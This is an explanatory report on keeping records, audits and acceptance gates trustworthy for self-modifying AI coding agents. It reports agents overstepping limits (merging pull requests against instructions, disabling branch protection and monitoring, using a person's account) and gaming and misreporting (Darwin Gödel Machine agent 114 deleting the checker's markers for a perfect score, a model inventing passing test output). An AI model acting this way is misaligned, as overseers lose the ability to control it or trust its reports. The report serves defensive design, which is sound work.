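Manji's main remedies are separate identities for agents, approvals that only people can give, and a record of each decision that agents cannot write to. Bashi AI had not tested any of the three.

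If agents had separate identities, GitHub would show when an agent opened, reviewed or merged a pull request. An agent could still approve changes, because an account with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews, so the rule that counts approvals has to exclude agents. One way is to list only people in the *code-owners file*, which names the accounts responsible for particular files, and require approval from someone on that list. Only people should be able to change the protection settings, or an agent could turn the requirement off.

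The restriction has to be in GitHub's settings, not only in the agents' instructions. In August, a Bashi AI agent that had been told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. The team later wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents. Only three were fully enforced by technical means, and 35 existed only as text.

If an agent writes "the lead approved this" in the log, that is only the agent's claim. A decision record is stronger evidence if it comes through a channel the agent can't use, such as an account whose credentials no agent holds. An agent could also forge a signed attestation if it can use the person's key. The person might still approve a change without reading it, but an investigator would at least know whom to ask.

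This would require a person to approve each of the 71 changes, so the company would lose some of the time it saves by using agents. The alternative is to let agents decide, and to record that they did and who authorized them. That would be a weaker control than two-person review, but the log would be accurate. Manji plans to disclose the agent-submitted approvals to the SOC 2 auditor. Three days after the study period ended, the agents were still using the lead's account.

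Only one of the eight items on Manji's checklist for teams was in place during the study: making merge tools read the required test result instead of a summary. Manji had also run the core gate check once, but not on a schedule. The untested items include logging every branch protection change with its author and reason, and putting a session identifier in each review. The identifier is also only the agent's own claim unless the agent has a separate account.

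### Approvals from GitHub's own AI reviewer

GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, reviews pull requests under its own name. Until September 2026 it could only comment. GitHub then announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that administrators can let Copilot's approval count towards the number of approvals a repository requires. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and GitHub withdraws the approval if new commits arrive. When the feature is enabled, Copilot's approval satisfies the requirement as a teammate's would, according to GitHub's documentation.

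GitHub has a stricter rule for changes that Copilot writes. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a person asks Copilot's coding agent for a change, that person's approval doesn't count towards the required number, so another reviewer has to approve it. The rule works only for changes that GitHub can identify as the agent's, so it doesn't help when an agent works through a person's account.

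A Copilot approval shows that Copilot was the reviewer. Since November, GitHub's API has also had fields that identify Copilot's reviews and comments, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026). But the administrator who switched the feature on, perhaps months earlier, is responsible for letting the approval count. The log therefore has to include the history of that setting, just as record 417 includes the name of the person who approved the gate's rule.

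The name "Copilot" also covers several evaluators. The cheapest tier, Lite, uses four AI reviewers and publishes a finding only if enough of them report it. The most expensive, Max, uses eight reviewers across three models, plus another to check and combine their findings. GitHub estimates that Lite caught 57% of issues and Max 67% (Pogorelec, 2026, *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*), though the comparison is rough because GitHub tested Max only on internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft. By these estimates, even Max missed about a third of the issues, so the provenance record should include the tier that approved a change.

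The log should also include the instructions that Copilot followed. Copilot reads a project's review instructions from the branch under review, which lets people try out new instructions before merging them. An agent could therefore weaken the instructions in the same pull request that Copilot is reviewing. An administrator can guard against this by excluding the instruction files from those that Copilot may approve, so that a person must approve any edit to them.

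## Can the record be trusted if the system can edit it?

Record 417 is useful to an investigator only if its contents haven't changed since the gate wrote it on 4 May. A coding agent can often edit any file in the project it works on. If the log is one of those files, the agent could change the score from 33 to 43 or delete the record. It might do so without intending to deceive, for example while clearing out files that looked unused. Permissions can prevent this, but they can fail, as they did when agents at Bashi AI switched off the protection settings. Cryptography can make an edit detectable afterwards, though it can't prevent one.

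### Hash chains

The hashes that identify versions in record 417 can also help protect the log. They come from a *cryptographic hash function* such as SHA-256, which produces 64 characters for a file of any size. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash.

A hash stored beside a record gives little protection, because anyone who edits the record can replace the hash too. A *hash chain* makes this harder by including each entry's hash in the calculation of the next one. Writing *r<sub>i</sub>* for the text of record *i*, *h* for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of text,

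$$
H_i = h(H_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i).
$$

The table shows four entries from the invented company's log, with hashes shortened to four characters. The last column shows the result after someone changed the score in record 417 from 33 to 43 and recalculated everything.

| Entry | Original contents | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 416 | Another team's proposal, rejected | 5b0c | 5b0c |
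| 417 | Retry rule: 33 tasks against 30, accepted | e71d | 02fa |
| 418 | Shorter instructions: 31 tasks against 33, rejected | 94c6 | b83e |
| 419 | Database tool: 36 tasks against 33, accepted | 3ad8 | 6f17 |

If the editor changes only the score, a program that recalculates the chain finds a mismatch at 417. If the editor also replaces 417's hash, the mismatch moves to 418, whose stored hash depends on the old one. The editor can remove every mismatch by recalculating all the later hashes, but then the chain ends in 6f17 instead of 3ad8. Anyone who wrote down 3ad8 can tell that the history has changed.

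Git's commits already form such a chain, since each commit's identifier depends on the previous one. A company that keeps its log in Git therefore gets this protection without building anything extra, provided that someone keeps a copy of the latest identifier where the agent can't change it.

### Merkle trees

Hash chains are awkward for an auditor who wants to check a single entry. Suppose the log has a million entries and the auditor holds only the last hash. To confirm that record 417 is in the log, the auditor has to recalculate the chain from 417 to the end, which requires every later record, including the confidential ones.

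A *Merkle tree* solves this by combining hashes in pairs. The program hashes each record, then hashes each pair of hashes, then each pair of those results, until only one hash, the *root*, remains. For the four entries above,

$$
\text{root} = h\bigl(h(a \,\|\, b) \,\|\, h(c \,\|\, d)\bigr),
$$

where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the hashes of records 416 to 419. To prove that 417 is in the log, the company gives the auditor the record itself and two hashes, *a* and *h*(*c* ‖ *d*). The auditor hashes the record to get *b*, combines it with *a*, combines the result with *h*(*c* ‖ *d*), and compares the answer with the root.

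Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576, proving that a log of a million entries contains a particular one takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The auditor doesn't need to see any other record. A similarly short proof can show that today's log contains all of last month's entries, unchanged and in the same order.

### What hashes cannot detect

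Hashes protect an entry only after a program has written it, so the hash chain is still valid if a generator tests a candidate without logging it. Numbering attempts consecutively helps, because a missing 418 would leave a gap between 417 and 419, but only if the pipeline assigns each number before the generator can discard the attempt. A company can also compare the log with a count that the generator doesn't control, such as the model provider's bill.

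An entry can also be false from the start. Bashi AI's merge script logged four merges as having passed their tests when they had not, and a hash chain would have preserved that mistake.

The third weakness is that someone who controls the whole log can alter entry 417, recalculate all the later hashes and present a chain with no mismatches. Only an outside copy of an old hash or root can expose this. If the gate sends the latest root to an auditor every hour, only entries added since the last root was sent can be rewritten unnoticed, so the company should choose the interval according to how much history it is willing to leave exposed.

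### Signed attestations and public logs

A *digital signature* identifies who wrote an entry, which a hash can't do. The writer signs the entry with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A signed entry can serve as an attestation. For example, the gate can sign a record that it applied rule 3 to harness version d27a and accepted that version.

*in-toto* is an open framework for such statements. An in-toto attestation has a *subject*, the hash of the file it describes, and a *predicate*, the claims about that file. For change 417, the subject would be the hash of version d27a, and the predicate could hold the scores, the evaluator's version and the gate's rule. If somebody later copies the attestation onto another version, the hashes won't match. The gate's private key, like a person's, must be kept where the generator can't use it.

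SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for protecting software against tampering. SLSA's *What's new* treats the in-toto specification as one of the authoritative definitions of its attestation format. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added a Source Track with requirements for how an organization writes, reviews and manages source code (SLSA, 2025). Tracks for build environments and dependencies were still in development then.

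SLSA's *Source* defines four levels:

- Level 1 requires version control.
- Level 2 requires an unbroken history and an attestation for each new version, which the hosting system must create at the time of the change. In Git, the system must block forced pushes, which can replace a branch's history.
- Level 3 requires the hosting system to enforce the organization's own rules, such as mandatory tests.
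- Level 4 requires two trusted people to review every change to a protected branch.

The rules must apply continuously. If an administrator switches off a required test and someone merges a change, the organization can claim the test was enforced only from the next version merged after it is switched back on. This helps investigators because a snapshot of the current settings would not reveal the gap.

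Level 4 also lets an organization exempt a "trusted robot" from two-person review, for example a bot that updates outside packages. SLSA defines a trusted robot as automation whose identity and code no one can influence alone. A gate program that accepts changes automatically could qualify if two people have to approve any change to it, but an agent that rewrites its own code doesn't fit the definition.

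SLSA lets the hosting system decide what the source attestation contains. A company that reaches Level 3 may therefore lack a signed record of the benchmark scores, and would have to add its own attestation for them.

Attestations are more useful when the signer can't secretly replace them. *Sigstore* is a free public service that signs software and records the signatures in a *transparency log*, an append-only public list built on a Merkle tree. The signer logs in with an existing account or uses the identity of an automated workflow, and Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts only minutes, so nobody has to guard a private key for years. If an agent signs something in the gate's name, the company can find the unfamiliar signature in the public log. But someone has to watch for such entries, and independent observers have to compare Merkle roots to check that the log's operator is showing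 everyone the same list.

Publishing an entry reveals who signed the file and when, which may be sensitive even though the file itself stays private. A company could instead publish one root a day for its whole internal log.

The same tools work for model weights. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes each of a model's files and signs the list of hashes, so a user can detect a change to even one of 70 billion weights. Like any signature, this one covers only the finished files and can't show which data and settings produced them.

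### Did the logged training produce this checkpoint?

Suppose the log records that the company trained checkpoint A on a certain dataset and obtained checkpoint B. An auditor can use hashes to confirm that they have the checkpoints and dataset listed in the log, but not that training A on this dataset produces B. Someone may have added other data or edited the weights afterwards.

The obvious test is to repeat the training, which costs as much as the original run. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed repeating only parts of it. The trainer saves a checkpoint every *k* steps, together with the settings and a list of the data used at each step. A verifier loads one checkpoint *W<sub>t</sub>*, repeats the next *k* steps, and compares the result *W′<sub>t+k</sub>* with the saved checkpoint *W<sub>t+k</sub>*. The segment passes if

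$$
d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) < \delta,
$$

where *d* measures the distance between two sets of weights and *δ* is a tolerance for differences between computers. Jia and colleagues designed this to settle disputes over who trained a model and to check work done by outside contractors.

In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues, a group that included the method's inventors, found that its verification was not robust, partly because hardware noise forces the verifier to accept small differences.

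*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) extended the idea to rules on large training runs. It calls the settings, data and intermediate checkpoints a *training transcript*, and its verifier also reruns selected segments. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), the verifier picks random segments only after the trainer has handed over the hashes of all the checkpoints. Otherwise, a trainer who knew which segments would be checked could run those honestly and falsify the rest.

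*SciCheck* (2026) uses the same order with a Merkle tree. The trainer publishes a root for each pass through the data. The verifier then selects segments using a random number generated after that, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger. The check also compares the error in a segment with the distance the weights moved during it, so a difference that would be negligible in a long segment can still count against a short one.

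Random checks are much better at catching widespread tampering than a single bad segment. If a run has 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats 10 at random, a trainer who falsified 100 segments has about a 65% chance of getting caught, compared with 1% for a trainer who falsified one. Missing a single bad segment matters because a small amount of data can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

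### Why reruns give different weights

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. If a computer that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it gets 100, because it rounds down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different GPU models combine the parts in different orders. The differences are tiny at first, but they can grow because each training step starts from the previous step's weights.

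A training library's "deterministic mode" usually guarantees the same answer only on the same machine. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that gives identical results on different hardware. The researchers, at Gensyn, a company that develops this kind of software, fixed the order of every sum, the rounding rules, the random numbers and the order of the data. They then trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights for 80,957 steps on 48 GPUs. They released the data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for each step. An auditor can replay any step on one ordinary computer, including some Apple machines, and the result has to match exactly.

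Training this way on the full cluster was about 5.2 times slower than with an optimized version of PyTorch, a standard training library, even without hashing. Calculating a hash at every step cut the speed by a further 22%. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of the delay from hashing, but not the rest of the slowdown. Exact replay also doesn't solve the sampling problem. One computer can't feasibly replay the whole run, so the researchers rely on many volunteers to check different steps, and an unchecked step could still hide a change. Auditors also have to trust Gensyn's proprietary library, which the replay software depends on.

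*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reduces the overhead by accepting weaker guarantees. The system writes a signed hash chain with one record per training step. Each record holds hashes of the data and training state, plus a compressed summary of the weights before and after the step. The summary at the end of one step has to match the summary at the start of the next, so a trainer can't simply swap in other weights between steps. The system also replays about 1% of steps, chosen at random, during training.

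Liu and Sharma tested models of 100 million to 2 billion weights. Training the largest took at most 19% longer with the system. When they spread altered data evenly across training, the system was nearly certain to detect amounts large enough for known poisoning attacks. The spread probably matters because it alters more steps. As a rough calculation, if each step has a 1% chance of being replayed, the system has a 99% chance of replaying at least one of 500 altered steps, but only a 1% chance of replaying a single altered step.

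The larger problem for a self-modifying system is where the recording program runs. Liu and Sharma assume that a dishonest trainer controls the training script, data, memory and storage. Their fast version runs the program that signs the records on the same machine and disguises its code, and they assume that the trainer can't extract, imitate or alter it. This is a strong assumption if the trainer is a capable coding agent with full access to the machine. Their formal proof relies on a stronger cryptographic method of running the program, which would be slower.

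A *zero-knowledge proof* could remove the need for this trust. It lets a verifier confirm that a computation was correct without repeating it or seeing the private data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each training step and combine the proofs into one certificate for the whole run. Fine-tuning is the natural starting point when it changes only a small added set of weights, called an adapter, and leaves the large model unchanged. Other proofs certify that a checkpoint reaches a claimed value of its training objective on inputs that an auditor chose. The computation they require doesn't depend on the length of the training run, but they don't show how the checkpoint was produced.

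According to *OVIG* (2026), cryptographic proofs still require too much computation for routine training of large models, and exact replay is difficult to use in training optimized for speed. For now, a company that accepts weight updates automatically can sign every checkpoint and replay a sample of training segments on the original hardware, but it would need much more computation to prove to an outsider that every step of a large run was performed as reported.

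### The Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the Darwin Gödel Machine to test whether a coding agent can improve by rewriting its own code while the underlying language model stays fixed. In one experiment, an agent disabled part of its own logging and got a perfect score.

The system begins with one agent and builds an archive. In each iteration, a program selects a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks and edits a copy of its code. The program tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The new agent doesn't have to outscore its parent, because a weaker agent may contain an idea that later proves useful. The archive records each agent's lineage. The agents cannot change the program that selects parents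 and maintains the archive.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind the agents, sometimes wrote text that looked like tool use without running a tool. In one example, it wrote a command to run six tests, then wrote output showing that all six had passed. Sakana AI, one of the organizations behind the project, explains in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that such text stayed in the agent's context, and the agent later treated it as evidence that its code had passed.

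Zhang and colleagues ran a separate 150-iteration experiment to see whether the system could fix this problem. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. It could earn up to one point on a task if its logs contained no invented tool use, and up to two if it had also used tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks.

To detect invented tool use, the researchers added special markers to the log whenever an agent ran a tool. If the model wrote the markers in its own text, the checker counted that as a fake tool call. The researchers hid the checker from the agents during self-editing, because agents exploited the score more often when they could see the checker. But the code that wrote the markers was in the agent's own files.

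Agent 114 reached a score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. The second removed the markers that the checker needed to detect invented tool use, although the instructions had told the agent not to change them. The agent then got full marks without solving the problem.

Agent 96 scored 1.67 and had made real progress. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls and then tried various ways to deal with invented calls, such as deleting them from the model's output. A gate based only on the highest score would have accepted agent 114 instead.

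The saved diff showed that three lines containing markers had been replaced with a block that logged the same information (the tool's name, input and result) in a different format. Sakana AI credits the traceable lineage with allowing the team to catch the problem quickly. But a comment in the new code described the edit as a switch to a structured format, and a reviewer who didn't know that the checker needed the markers could easily have taken it for a harmless tidy-up. The researchers knew what the markers were for and had an unexpectedly perfect score to investigate. A company that accepts hundreds of changes a day may not have that knowledge or such a clear reason to look.

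### Keeping the log out of the generator's reach

A generator should not be able to change the log, the evaluator or the gate that judges its work. The Infinity Machine's protected files follow this rule for the scoring programs and the gate. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents could not change the checker or the archive either, but agent 114 still got a false score by changing what the checker read.

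The rule must therefore also cover the evaluator's inputs. An engineer can check which program wrote each piece of evidence that a gate uses, and whether the generator can edit that program. If the environment that runs the tools had written the log, the checker would have had a separate record of which tools ran, even if agent 114 had changed its own account.

As at Bashi AI, written instructions are not enough to enforce the boundary. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reported two incidents in which OpenAI's agents weakened safety monitoring after interpreting routine coding instructions as permission to do so. It is more reliable to run the logging program on a separate machine, under an account the agent can't use. The agent can send it new entries but has no command for changing or deleting old ones. The logging program then sends its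 latest root to someone outside the company, or at least outside the team that runs the agent.

Someone still has to be able to repair the evaluator and the gate, and anyone who can repair them could also alter them to let a bad change through. These edits also need to be recorded, and preferably approved by a second person. SLSA similarly recommends that removing material from a project's history require an administrator and at least one other trusted person. It permits such removals only for legal or privacy reasons.

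Restricting write access stops a generator from editing its evaluator, but the generator can still get a false score in other ways. If the evaluator is a language model, the generator's text may mislead it. If the evaluator is a fixed set of tests, the generator may learn to pass them without doing the intended work.

Putting parts of the system off limits also prevents the generator from improving them. Zhang and colleagues kept the Darwin Gödel Machine's selection process fixed because of limited computing resources, and suggest that future agents might rewrite it to speed up their own improvement. They also suggest creating an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system. The two ideas are compatible if the generator can propose changes to the selection process but a separate gate, which only people can change, decides whether to accept them.

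## Does the recorded evidence show that the change was an improvement?

The conclusion drawn from a record can be wrong even if every field is accurate. Record 417 correctly shows that the agent solved 33 benchmark tasks with the retry rule and 30 without it. That is good evidence for the rule only if the difference wasn't due to luck and solving those tasks is what the company needs from its agent.

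### The best of 80 candidates

Suppose a generator writes 80 candidates, and none is better than the current version. Each would solve 50% of all the tasks the agent might face. The evaluator scores each candidate on 50 independent tasks, so the standard error of a score is

$$
\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.071,
$$

or about 7 points. Most candidates will score between 43% and 57%, but the gate is interested in the highest score. The highest of 80 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.43 standard errors above the mean, so the winner's expected score is about 50 + 2.43 × 7.1 = 67%. That is 17 points too high, although nobody has cheated and no test is faulty.

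Testing the winner on 200 new tasks would expose the error. The standard error would be 3.5 points, and the winner would very probably score between 43% and 57%. Only the winner needs this check, so it adds just 200 task attempts to the 80 × 50 = 4,000 already used in the search.

Suppose the log keeps only the winner, which scored 33 out of 50. A careful reader might calculate that an agent with a true success rate of 50% has a 1.6% chance of scoring at least 33, and conclude that the gain is real. If the log keeps all 80 candidates, the reader can calculate that there is a 73% chance of at least one scoring that high even if every candidate's true rate is 50%.

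The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 11 points for 10 candidates to 23 points for 1,000. It shrinks as the test set grows, and with 5,000 tasks per candidate, the best score among 80 candidates would be less than 2 points too high. Real candidates also differ in quality, so the winner may well be better than the average candidate, but its score will still tend to overstate how good it is.

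### One test set over many rounds

Self-modifying agents often use the same tasks in every round, so the generator can learn about those tasks from earlier results as well as benefit from luck.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an extreme case in *The Ladder* (2015), a paper on machine-learning competitions. A contestant has to label *n* test items as yes or no and submits *k* sets of random guesses. The contestant keeps the sets that scored above half and takes a majority vote among them for each item. The vote beats chance on the test set by an amount proportional to √(*k*/*n*), but it is no better than chance on other items.

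Reusing a lucky score can also block real improvements. Suppose the gate keeps the winner's 33 out of 50 as the score to beat. A later candidate with a true rate of 60%, a real gain of ten points, has only about a 16% chance of solving 34 or more. Scoring both versions on fresh tasks avoids this.

If fresh tasks are scarce, a program can limit what the generator learns from the old ones. In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues let developers use one dataset freely but put a second, the holdout, behind a program. When a developer asks for a candidate's score, the program compares its results on the two datasets. If they roughly agree, it returns the score from the first dataset, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they disagree, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and reduces a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the developers need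 a new holdout.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is a similar remedy for leaderboards. It reports a new score only if it beats the best so far by at least a set step, and otherwise repeats the old best. With a step of 0.01, a score between 0 and 1 can rise at most 100 times, so even thousands of submissions reveal little. The error in the reported best score is at most of order

$$
\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.
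$$

Ignoring the logarithm and constants, this is about 0.05 for 10,000 test items and 0.27 for 50, so the method gives little protection on a small agent benchmark. Both remedies also assume that the generator sees only scores, but the generator of change 417 read the logs of failed tasks, which contain far more information.

### Fresh tasks for every candidate

Lonkar's Evidence-Governed Evolution framework avoids reuse altogether. The company freezes each candidate, then draws tasks that the generator has never seen and runs both the candidate and the current version on them. The gate uses the average difference in score, *d̄*, over *n* tasks.

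Fresh tasks don't help if the evaluator is wrong, as it was about the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114. The framework therefore needs a second sample of *m* tasks, on which a more trusted procedure, such as a panel of people, also judges both versions. The average amount by which the evaluator exaggerates the candidate's advantage is *w̄*. The gate then calculates a cautious estimate of the true improvement:

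$$
L = \bar d - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/e)}{n}} - \left(\bar w + \sqrt{\frac{8\ln(1/e)}{m}}\right).
$$

The square-root terms allow for random error in each sample. At least one main objective must have an *L* above a minimum gain set in advance. For each protected ability, the gate compares the candidate with a fixed older version, and *L* may not fall below a set tolerance.

The number *e* is the permitted chance of error in one calculation. For the *j*th candidate and *R* tests per candidate, it is

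$$
e_j = \frac{3\alpha}{\pi^2 j^2 R}.
$$

Because *e<sub>j</sub>* shrinks quickly, the chance of ever wrongly accepting a candidate stays below *α*, however many the generator proposes. The 100th candidate therefore faces a stricter test than the first, a correction missing from the example of the 80 candidates.

This protection needs a lot of data. With *α* at 5% and three tests, the first square root for the first candidate is 46 points on a 50-task benchmark. Change 417 gained 6 points, so its *L* would be −40 points even with a perfect evaluator. The Infinity Machine's gate, with its band of 0.03 and five tasks, would be even further from meeting this standard. The table shows Lonkar's calculation of how many observations would be enough, for each test, to make acceptance very likely when the true gain is 10 points above the required minimum.

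| Candidate | Fresh tasks | Tasks for checking the evaluator | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 16,913 | 67,651 | 84,564 |
| 10 | 31,650 | 126,597 | 158,247 |
| 100 | 46,386 | 185,543 | 231,929 |

These are worst-case figures, and a tighter statistical analysis could reduce them, but few companies could pay people to judge 67,651 pairs of results for one proposed edit. The method is more realistic when the trusted procedure is a program, such as a slow but exact checker.

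Lonkar tested the formulas in a simulation of 3,000 campaigns with ten candidates each. Harmful candidates lowered the true score by 10 points, but the evaluator overrated every candidate by 25. A gate that didn't check the evaluator accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of the campaigns, and the full method accepted none. With 5,000 tasks in each sample, the full method missed about a third of the good candidates. With 20,000 it missed none, though the good candidates had a large true gain of 25 points.

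The protection disappears if the second sample is unrepresentative. In another simulation, the evaluator overrated candidates by 25 points in the main sample but by only 5 in the sample meant to measure that error. The gate accepted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 campaigns, despite using 100,000 tasks per sample. The formulas also require independent tasks, so ten tasks from one user's session can't count as ten observations. Lonkar hasn't tried the framework on a real agent.

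Two of its rules for logs would be useful even to a company that can't afford the full method. The first is to record "inconclusive" separately from "rejected". Both results keep the current version in use, but only a rejection is evidence against the candidate. The second is to record each replacement of the fixed older version, along with the loss the company tolerated. If a company permits a 2-point loss at each of five replacements, and candidates may be 3 points worse than the latest fixed version, the agent can end up 13 points below the original without breaking a rule.

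### Counting what a change breaks

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, separate the tasks that the current agent fails from those it solves. Let *Z* be the share of tasks it fails, and *L* the candidate's gain on those, counted as a share of all tasks (a different *L* from Lonkar's). Let *D* be the average change, in either direction, in the success rate on the tasks it solves. If every change on those tasks were a loss, the overall gain would be *L* − (1 − *Z*)*D*, so

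$$
\text{gain} \ge L - (1-Z)D.
$$

The original agent failed 20 of the 50 tasks, so *Z* was 0.4. After change 417, the agent solved six of those 20, so *L* was 6/50, or 0.12. It also failed three of the 30 tasks it had solved before, so *D* was 0.1. The formula gives 0.12 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, or three more tasks out of 50, which matches the record.

These are estimates from one run per task, so the gate has to leave room for error. Cai and colleagues' Two-Gate rule sets a minimum *τ* for the estimate of *L* and a maximum *δ* for the estimate of *D*. It also requires

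$$
\tau - \varepsilon_L - (1 - \hat Z + \varepsilon_Z)(\delta + \varepsilon_D) > 0,
$$

where *Ẑ* is the estimate of *Z* and each *ε* is the margin of error for one quantity. The left-hand side is then a guaranteed gain, except with a small probability fixed in advance, and the guaranteed gains of successive changes add up. The proof assumes that the test tasks represent what users ask for, and the company has to collect new reference data after every accepted change.

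The rule eventually stops approving anything. As the agent improves, fewer failures remain to fix, but the rule still subtracts the full permitted loss *δ* and the errors. For example, if *δ* and the combined error are both 5 points, the rule can't approve even a good change to an agent that already succeeds on about 90.5% of tasks. Cai and colleagues offer a second rule that can approve some of these changes because it subtracts the candidate's measured losses instead of the permitted maximum. But the remaining gains are small, and in the worst case, the minimum number of test runs needed to confirm a gain doubles each time the distance to a perfect score halves.

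They also ran an experiment on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. Three methods of generating harness edits produced 96 outputs each. A gate judged each valid edit on 48 tasks, and the researchers then audited all of them on 56 other tasks, running each three times. The target was an *L* of at least 0.05 and a *D* of at most 0.5.

In the audit, 37, 25 and 33 edits met the target, a total of 95 out of 288. The gate had approved only two edits, both among the 95, so there were no visible errors in its approvals. However, it had rejected the other 93, which later appeared to meet the target.

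One of these edits fixed seven of the 48 validation tasks, an improvement of 0.146. The lower confidence bound on that improvement was only 0.038, below the 0.05 the gate required. In the audit, the current agent succeeded in 56 of 168 runs and the edited one in 89. A company in this situation would have kept a clearly worse agent because 48 tasks were too few to establish the improvement.

The 93 missed edits are probably an overcount, since some will have met the audit target by luck. Of the three candidates that looked strongest in the original audit, only this one still met the target with statistical confidence when the researchers repeated the audit. The target was also looser than the theory requires. On this edit's audit tasks, a permitted *D* of 0.5 would require an *L* above 0.15 to guarantee an overall gain. The experiment shows how many improvements a small validation set can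 miss, but it doesn't test the full Two-Gate rule.

### A gate for rules that agents write themselves

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a change fixes one problem and causes another. The agents in the study write new rules for themselves while working, and a separate program selects which ones to keep.

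A model scores the agent's progress after every turn. A low score may mean only that the agent is halfway through a long job, so the program waits until progress stalls or the score drops more than 0.15 below its best so far. It then checks a second set of measurements, such as whether the agent called the right tool with the right arguments. If one of these has also fallen below its threshold, the program saves the session as evidence for testing new rules. Otherwise, the program tells the agent about the trend, but the session can't count toward making a rule permanent.

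To test a rule, the program replays up to three sessions with the failure and up to two in which the agent did something well. The rule must raise the score that prompted it by at least 0.05 in one failed session, and no measured score may fall by 0.05 or more in any session.

In 16 runs with four models, replay led the program to accept 420 rules and reject 383. Of the rejected rules, 211 (55%) had fixed the original problem but made something else worse. A gate that tested only the original problem would have accepted 631 rules, a third of which had a known harmful effect. Two sessions can't cover everything the agent used to do well, so some of the accepted rules probably did harm too. But an agent's behavior varies from run to run and the program replayed each session only once, so some of the 211 may have been harmless.

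The record of an accepted rule has to include which test the rule passed. When replay was impossible, the program checked only whether the failure became less common over the next three sessions, not whether the rule caused harm elsewhere. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it used only this weaker test and rejected no rules.

During development, the model that scored the agents was biased against use of the harness's own read-only tools. It blamed such calls in 14% of a sample of its explanations and gave 31 false scores of zero. After the researchers told it to treat these tools neutrally, the share of explanations blaming them fell to 0.17% and the number of false zeros to one, in a sample of 4,800. Tayebati and colleagues point out that a false alarm can't make a rule permanent by itself, because the rule still has to pass validation. But the same evaluation service supplies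 the corroborating scores and usually the replay scores, so a shared bias could get through all the stages. The new instruction removed most of the bias, and the researchers didn't test how well corroboration would have worked without it.

Rules that pass individually can still do harm together. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, one model with the harness began 1.7 points ahead of the same model without it and finished 1.6 points behind, while its active rules grew from 13 to 70. The program also retested the whole set on saved sessions, but it checked for a large drop in a single session, and this decline was small and spread across many tasks.

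Tayebati and colleagues also say that the gate can't detect harm to behaviour that no saved session contains or no score measures, and they assume that the agent isn't trying to get around it. Task scores were higher with the harness in all 16 comparisons, though only two differences were statistically clear. The study didn't include a comparison with agents that kept every rule they wrote, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the gate.

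### Passing tests and being acceptable

Even a large, fresh set of tests can miss faults that it doesn't check for. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs in which a coding agent had tested its own patch and seen it pass. Hidden tests then determined whether the patch was correct. The patch failed them in 28% of runs where the agent had run the file or module that the hidden tests belonged to, and in 40% of runs where it had run other tests from the project. If an entry records only "tests passed", a reader can't tell which of these tests the agent ran.

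METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared hidden tests with software maintainers' judgment. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, and 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted. They didn't know who or what had written each patch. They would have merged only 68% of the human-written patches.

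METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted by maintainers got an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the models scored 24 points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests after this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it. Even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style, but others didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code.

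The patches came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, which had one attempt and no chance to respond to a review. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do. But one attempt without a review is the relevant case for a gate that accepts a patch as soon as its tests pass. The baseline is also uncertain because it rests on 47 patches, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

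Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that tests written for one fix may fail a correct solution that works differently. METR found this in only one of 27 issues where maintainers looked at patches that had failed, but a sample that small can't rule out a higher rate. The chance that a correct change was rejected is another reason to keep rejected candidates and their full test output.

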